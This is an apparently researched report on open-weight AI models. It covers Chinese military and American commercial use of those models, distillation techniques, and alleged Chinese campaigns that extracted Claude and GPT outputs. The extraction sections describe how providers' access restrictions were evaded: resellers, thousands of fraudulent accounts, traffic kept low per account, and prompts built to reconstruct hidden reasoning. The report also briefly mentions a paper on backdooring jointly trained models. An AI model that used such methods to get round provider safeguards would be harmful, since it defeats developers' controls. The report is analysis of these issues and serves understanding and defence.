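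These notices show what a buyer wanted, but they don't prove that a supplier delivered it or that soldiers used it. The two cyber ranges may be a single project, since both notices list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. If so, the military was still trying to buy the system 16 months after the first notice. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that tenders can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

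Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that companies, most of them private, had won PLA contracts to build tools with DeepSeek. They also quote a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets and said that his team was using DeepSeek in research. Police forces were running pilots, but they mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

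Claims about combat are harder to assess. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products it found had been built. According to IANS, the congressional investigators identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

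Cheung and Lau describe complaints from Chinese military specialists about unstable response times, small tests and overly aggressive choices of targets. Experts at an army academy considered R1 too big for small vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. But the two models have the same number of weights, so either the experts meant some smaller variant or they didn't know the models well.

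Open weights save the PLA time, because any contractor can put a model on an isolated network without negotiating with its developer. The PLA would probably have had DeepSeek and Qwen even if their developers had never published them, since Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, and a developer can install a closed model on a customer's own servers.

American weights could still reach the PLA under a Chinese name. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 tender is probably the model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. But the laboratory had an alternative, since it asked for Qwen-32B in the same notice. Keeping American weights closed would not have cut off every American source. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers have also trained military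 systems with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### American products on Chinese weights

Weights now also flow from China to the United States. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. They used three American companies as case studies, and Bot Mutiny summarises what the companies disclosed:

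- Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 cases and calls. They run on infrastructure in the United States.
- Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi, which the public learned only after an outside developer identified the base.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs.

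The evidence here is stronger than for most of the military cases because these products are in daily use. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anysphere had advertised Composer 2 as equal to leading American systems at a lower price. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

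The companies' gain depends on what they would have used instead. They could have paid more for a closed American model or accepted a weaker open one. In the latest ranking the investigators consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one built into a larger system would take up to six months. For most of its uses, then, DoorDash seems to gain a lower bill or somewhat better results rather than the ability to do something new.

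This weakens the chairmen's main comparison. They warn of a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Replacing a model is much easier than that if DoorDash is right, although a company under investigation has a reason to make switching sound simple. The chairmen have a stronger argument when they say that companies may not know which model a supplier has used, as Cursor's customers didn't know about Kimi.

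Broader figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence of real use. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but cautions that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue. Sequoia cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

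American model developers benefit too. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia points out that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this use of their models' outputs.

### Whose rival gains?

Releasing a model openly may help the publishing country more than its rival. American companies save money and time by using China's open models, but the House chairmen believe that China gains more in the end, because free models win users whom Chinese companies can charge later. They cite newer licences that, like Kimi K3's, put extra conditions on large commercial users.

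*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, describes how a model's publisher also benefits from widespread adoption, because outsiders improve and adapt the model, which attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Alibaba can learn from the published variants, but it has no automatic right to see how Airbnb uses Qwen privately.

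Both countries can gain at once. Anysphere gets a cheap base for its product this year, and Moonshot may get a paying customer for the next version. Which gains more depends on how good the alternatives are and whether the next version stays open.

Military use is hard to weigh against these commercial effects, since even a small military gain could matter more than millions of downloads. But while good Chinese models are available, withholding American weights of similar quality would deny the PLA very little. Just Security argues that withholding them would mainly push other users towards Chinese models. That argument doesn't apply to the best closed American models, because publishing their weights would give the PLA something it couldn't get from a Chinese developer until Chinese models caught up.

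## How does distillation cut costs, and does it depend on open release?

Distillation gives a rival some of the benefit of another model's training without the cost of repeating it. The rival trains a model, called the student, using a finished model, called the teacher. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, learn from text the teacher has generated, or generate its own text for the teacher to score. Only the second method works easily with a closed model.

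### Copying the teacher's probabilities

For each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the student learns only which token came next, whereas a teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers were nearly right. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives an example from image recognition. A good classifier gives a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than of being a carrot.

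Such tiny probabilities barely affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened them first with a temperature T:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all options. If three options have logits of 10, 5 and 1, their probabilities at the normal temperature of 1 are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5 they are 65%, 24% and 11%, so the student also gets a clear signal about the second and third options.

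The student then learns by reducing this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log q_c(1)] + λ × T² × [−Σ_i p_i(T) log q_i(T)]

Here p is the teacher's probabilities, q is the student's, c is the correct option, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's influence. The first part is the ordinary training loss, and the second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature to T weakens the second part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate.

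Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained on the outputs of a larger network, which itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the larger network assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

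Language models can use the same loss in a simpler form. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports that students performed best at a temperature of 1 and that dropping the first part of the loss made no noticeable difference.

This method needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers for each position. Anyone with the weights can compute them, but a closed service may reveal only the highest few or none. The teacher and student models also have to split text into the same tokens, or engineers have to convert between their vocabularies, so even an open teacher isn't always convenient.

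### Learning from the teacher's answers

Training on written answers takes less from the teacher:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks.
2. The teacher writes one or more answers to each.
3. The developer discards the bad ones, for example those whose final result is wrong.
4. The student trains on the rest as it would on any other text.

The loss for one answer is −Σ_n log q(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1}), where q is the student's probability, x is the prompt and y_n is the nth token of the teacher's answer. The loss doesn't include the teacher's probabilities, so training the student doesn't require the teacher's weights or logits.

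The teacher's probabilities still influence the result when the student learns only from sampled text. If the teacher gives a token a 70% chance, it will write that token in about 70 of 100 samples. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* therefore describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so training on it leads the student towards the same goal as training on the probabilities themselves. But the student may need many samples to learn what a developer with the weights could calculate directly. Keeping the weights private therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

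A weakness of this method is that the student practises only on text the teacher would write. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that an early mistake can put the student in a situation that never came up in training, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in.

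Open weights still help a rival that only wants text. The rival pays for hardware instead of a fee per token, and no provider can close its account. It also sees everything the model writes, including the reasoning before the final answer, which closed services generally don't offer. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert explains that developers who want that reasoning from a closed service have to get around the way the service is meant to work, and that answers without it would be very hard to train on.

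### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids the grandmaster problem by having the student write the text. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, and each token gets a penalty:

penalty_n = log q(y_n) − log p(y_n)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 1%, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9; it is zero if both gave the token the same chance. The average penalty over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

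In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. Distillation gave the largest penalties to the tokens where the solution went wrong. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt, so it takes many attempts to identify the faulty step.

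Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on student models with 77 million to 800 million weights and a teacher model with about 3 billion. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, the students improved roughly twice as much as they did with older distillation methods.

Alibaba's Qwen team later reported that distillation improved an 8-billion-weight model more than reinforcement learning did, in about a tenth of the chip hours. The model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

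Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that reaching 70% through more training on written answers would have taken 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher also had to write the answers. Both estimates are extrapolations, because nobody ran the longer training.

For this method, the teacher has to score text it didn't write. A rival with the teacher's weights can do that easily, but a chat service normally returns only the text it generates. The rival could ask a closed model to grade the student's work in words, but Lambert considers such grading messy and the strongest models too expensive for it.

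| Method | What the teacher supplies | Usable with a closed model? | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Rarely | Usually the only way to do it |
| Learning from answers | Text | Yes, unless the provider blocks it | The full reasoning, and access that nobody can withdraw |
| On-policy distillation | Its probability for each token the student wrote | Only if the service scores submitted text | Usually the only way to do it with another company's model |

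A developer with strong models of its own can use distillation without another company's weights. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier laboratories now use on-policy distillation to combine their own specialist models, as DeepSeek did for V4. Nvidia used more than ten specialists as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such teachers are usually the same size as the student, and each has had extra reinforcement learning in one subject.

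Zhipu used an earlier version of GLM-5 as the teacher to recover skills the model had lost in later training. Anysphere's Composer 2.5 is its own teacher. The engineers put a hint in the prompt, then train the model to behave the same way without the hint.

### The imitators of 2023

In the first wave of low-cost imitation, in 2023, developers took open or leaked models, above all Meta's Llama, and trained them on text from ChatGPT. These imitations included Alpaca and Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

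Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building imitation models. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversation. They did not need OpenAI's service to collect the broad set of conversations, because people had already posted so many online. Their largest source was ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats, which provided about 50,000 conversations.

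Human raters scored the imitators highly, mostly because of their style. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated around 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. In one case the imitator explained a reinforcement learning method in ChatGPT's format, with a similar introduction, list and summary, but got the content completely wrong.

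Training on more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than its imitators, and that a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference.

Imitation worked better when the goal was narrow and the training data covered it. After training on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered, a Llama model quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type.

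Distillation can also depend on open release in a second way, through the student model. In these projects the teacher was closed, but the student was an open or leaked model. Someone who cannot afford pretraining needs a base model that already has most of the knowledge.

### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers, including intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. Training a student model on traces gives it examples of the procedure as well as the results, whereas finished answers contain mostly results.

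Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a model to produce such traces without showing it any. Starting from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, they had the model try each question 16 times and rewarded attempts that reached the right answer. The reward for an attempt counted only in comparison with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

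Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also wrote longer solutions and rechecked its steps more often. Further training produced R1, which wrote more readable answers and was better at general tasks.

For distillation, the researchers then put together 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly 600,000 of them were reasoning problems, for which they kept only correct solutions. They trained several open Qwen2.5 and Llama models on this text, going through it two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 students got these scores, in per cent:

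| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
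| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME, and the smallest scored just over a third as high. The smallest still beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it fell well behind in science and programming. The two smallest students started with an advantage because they were built from versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics.

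These results fit what Gudibande's team had found about narrow imitation. Mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens in DeepSeek's dataset, and the students did best in mathematics. The students also had better base models and almost 30 times as much text as the largest dataset Gudibande's team used. DeepSeek's researchers didn't test these causes separately, so the results can't be credited to the traces alone.

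The training made three passes through 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-weight model. This takes about 2.5×10²¹ FLOP, which would cost less than $4,000 at DeepSeek's price per operation. The researchers put the cost of creating the examples at $10,000 and the cost of the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero and R1 at $284,000.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight model. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the version distilled from R1, which also cost less to train.

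The student models learned only from text, so this success did not strictly depend on R1's weights. A closed model that showed its full reasoning would have worked as well. But the open release lets anyone generate more reasoning traces on any subject.

Some developers have also published the traces, so a rival doesn't have to run a teacher model. OpenThoughts-3, for example, is a public collection of traces generated by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab got its 8-billion-weight model to 60% on AIME by training on answers to 400,000 of the collection's prompts.

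### When a teacher saves computation

A teacher is worth having only if the student learns more from it than from the same amount of ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. In slightly simplified form, they count the cost like this:

total FLOP ≈ 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. The switches a and b are each 1 if the student's developer has to supply the compute for the term it multiplies, and 0 if not.

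Training a student model with 7 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes 8.4×10²¹ FLOP. Running a teacher with 70 billion weights to produce the outputs for those tokens takes 2.8×10²² FLOP, more than three times as much. If the teacher was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, its training took 5.9×10²³ FLOP, 70 times as much as the student's. A rival that distils the teacher doesn't have to repeat that training, however it gets the outputs. If it downloads saved outputs, it only has to train the student. If it downloads an open teacher, it also has to run it, and if it uses a closed teacher, it pays the provider's price instead.

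Busbridge and colleagues found that whether distillation saves computation depends on whether a teacher model already exists. If one does, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it is better off training the student directly. The saving comes from computation that somebody has already paid for, so rivals can benefit more than the teacher's own developer.

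A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to match, and eventually the student gets worse. Busbridge and his co-authors call this the capacity gap. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, and size is only one factor in that.

Their law predicts students' errors to within about 1%, but only in predicting English web text during pretraining. The experiments used the teacher's full output probabilities and did not cover reasoning traces. They support the general rule about who pays for the teacher better than they support any particular figure for a frontier model.

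### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examined whether a company could make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not ten-fold.

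It offered three pieces of evidence, all of them indirect:

- The students of R1 reached their scores on GPQA with several times less pretraining compute than other models needed, and their scores on MATH with hundreds of times less or better. A saving that varies this much between two tests says little about general ability.
- Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six-fold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
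- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the small models do considerably worse on some tests, especially of factual recall.

Epoch AI also states that R1's student models learned from its full probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe training on text alone. This correction makes the R1 evidence more relevant to closed models, because it shows what a rival might gain without access to the teacher's probabilities. OpenAI's mini models are less relevant, since OpenAI has complete access to its own teacher models.

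At the rate training compute has been growing, a ten-fold disadvantage in compute amounts to a lag of about 20 months. If "several-fold" means three to five, a three-fold saving would cut that lag to about 10 months and a five-fold saving to about 6.

Unlike a published architecture, which the leader can use too, distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

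But distillation lowers costs only for abilities the teacher model already has, and the follower must wait for access to the teacher and then train its own model. Epoch AI warns that leading companies could reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers. It would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

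### How much of the final model comes from a teacher?

Several commentators have credited most of China's progress in AI to distillation from American models. Beren Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, thinks they have greatly exaggerated its effect. Lambert was answering the analyst Ben Thompson's narrower claim that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important.

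Both describe distilled text mainly as a way to get a model to start reasoning usefully. Developers use it late in pretraining or early in post-training, and the model then improves through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before developers expanded reinforcement learning, because imitation then accounted for a larger share of the improvement over the base model.

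To develop R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of traces from R1-Zero, rewritten to be easier to read. The model then scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% without these examples, so they were not necessary for mathematical ability, though they made R1 more readable and better at following instructions.

R1-Zero may have had indirect help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. But they also tried reinforcement learning on a Qwen model from August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary version. So reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without traces from another reasoning model, although this was a small model with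 a modest score.

The starting point matters more when a model can barely solve any of the problems. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct attempt. If distilled examples raise the success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%. Distilled examples that add only five points to the score could therefore save a great deal of computation later.

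Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success but thinks developers can get it without a teacher model. They can let the model make many attempts, train it on the few that succeed and repeat the process, though this takes more computation. In his view, getting that initial success is rarely the main obstacle. It is harder to build enough varied tasks, stop the model from exploiting flaws in them and check its answers reliably, and a teacher's answers don't solve those problems. Lambert thinks distillation is most valuable in new subjects, such as the research-level physics of the CritPt test, where American developers are far ahead. A rival could collect some answers from frontier models for a first round of training but would still have much work to do.

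Developers can also use human experts instead of distillation. Millidge says Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts at home, but he suspects they use models because these are far cheaper. If he is right, distillation saves them the difference in price and the time it takes to organise the experts. He doesn't estimate the size of this saving. He has a stake in the argument, because Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs.

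Distillation can supply most of the reasoning ability of a cheap, small model and still be only the first step in building one that competes with the best. In tests on small models, it beat reinforcement learning on AIME by about 26 points at DeepSeek and about 7 at Alibaba, but in both cases the student could learn from a much more capable model. A developer close to the frontier can't find a teacher that far ahead.

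### Does the teacher have to be the best model?

A smaller model can be a better teacher than the strongest one available. Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher was often a smaller one that nobody expected. Similarly, Thinking Machines Lab found that an 8-billion-weight teacher worked slightly better for its 8-billion-weight student than the 32-billion-weight teacher from the same family. The capacity gap may explain some of this, though a model's style of reasoning could also matter.

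This reduces the value of access to the newest closed model and makes open models more useful as substitutes. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. A rival that lost access to Claude or GPT could turn to Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen, and would get their full reasoning and probabilities. Without those open models, it could go back to collecting text from closed ones. While both routes exist, closing one would remove only part of what a rival gains from distillation.

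Open release makes more difference to a company or military laboratory with no strong model of its own than to a leading developer. It provides a base model to train and a teacher model that can grade the student's attempts, both of which a leading developer can produce itself. But in a subject where only a closed frontier model succeeds, a leading developer can't get a first set of good answers from its own models or from weaker open ones.

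## What do the alleged extraction campaigns show?

During 2026, American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of collecting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an enormous scale to train competing models. The alleged targets were closed models, so these extraction campaigns show what a rival can gain without released weights. If the campaigns worked well, open release gives rivals less than it seems to, because they already had a cheap alternative. But it is much harder to establish that the campaigns worked well than that they happened.

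### Four companies and 45 million exchanges

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this restriction through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Its prompts had Claude solve reasoning problems, grade answers against lists of criteria, and write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that could have led to it, which would partly substitute for Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic traced the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

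Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, images and the use of software tools. The requests' metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding by AI agents, which work through many steps on their own. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running and could compare its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. Of the three cases, this one gives the best reason to think the answers were meant to train a particular MiniMax model.

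Alibaba's alleged campaign was larger than the other three combined. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two senators in a letter dated 10 June, seen by Reuters, that the campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A busy customer might make that many, which helps explain why such traffic is hard to spot.

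Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its February attributions, which it based on network addresses, request details, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Two competitors made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported extraction attempts against Gemini.

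Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. It had also not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His objection is to Anthropic's motives and leaves open whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

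### How much training text is that?

Lambert converted the February figures into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The same assumption can be applied to each company:

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
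|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion |

DeepSeek's researchers used 4.3 billion tokens to train the models distilled from R1. Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, was trained on a set of 20 billion tokens at the same stage, and he thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. Moonshot collected two to four times as much text as the Olmo set contains, and Alibaba 14 to 36 times as much. Training on Moonshot's text would take little compute, since even 85 billion tokens is less than 0.6% of what its Kimi K2 model processed in pretraining.

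These volumes may be far too high. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange. If it means one request and one reply, an agent that takes 50 steps to fix a program produces 50 exchanges, and each request repeats most of the earlier text. If the full record of such a task is 25,000 tokens long, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 260,000 tasks and 6.5 billion tokens of distinct text, a third of the Olmo set instead of 16 times as much. American security agencies later wrote of "billions" of tokens in "millions" of exchanges. Taken literally, that would be about 1,000 tokens per exchange, but the wording is too loose to confirm either estimate.

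Not all of the text would become training material, either. Lambert notes that developers often have a strong model clean up data they already own, which uses many tokens but produces only a few good ones for training.

He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next model. DeepSeek already had R1 and could produce similar traces, so a few more from Claude would add little. A developer without a reasoning model could have done much more with the same exchanges. On his own assumption, they contain between a third and nine-tenths as much text as it took to turn ordinary Qwen models into good reasoners.

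### Evidence from Chinese documents

Anthropic could see the requests but not what happened to the answers. Chinese documents give some idea of that. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of Reuters reporters who examined more than 300 of them, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements.

In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can then reuse it.

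The review shows that Chinese universities and companies use answers from American models as training data and often write about it openly. Companies have also developed software to automate this. The government encourages distillation in general, especially for manufacturing, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. The published projects are tiny compared with the alleged campaigns and mostly produced small or specialised models. They don't show how much American models contributed to Alibaba's or Moonshot's best models.

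The main source on military uses is Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), a study of dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. A university team working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police improved a model with answers from InstructGPT, an even older OpenAI system. A second university, which has roots in the arms industry, distilled Claude into a text classifier that it proposed for monitoring social media.

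Researchers with military ties have distilled closed American models, at least for narrow tasks. Because publication takes a year or two, Cheung suspects that current work goes further than the papers show. But some of the papers are weaker evidence than he suggests. He cites one as an attempt to avoid detection in distillation attacks, but its title describes a way of planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together.

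Cheung also describes a test in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences pushed Chinese models to reveal their origins. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Lambert attributes such answers to training on text taken from American services. DeepSeek-V3's answer could also come from OpenAI answers on the web pages in its training data. Either way, the test can't show how much the models learned from that text.

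### Washington's accusations

In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

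Penalties came more slowly than accusations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

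The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text, and it can carry over to another model trained on that text. Like the slips about identity, it would be evidence of where some training text came from but not of how the Chinese developer obtained it.

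China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This could be a good argument against distillation from a model released a few weeks earlier, but it doesn't rule out distillation from the previous year's models.

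On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on alleged extraction campaigns by six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). The agencies called the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

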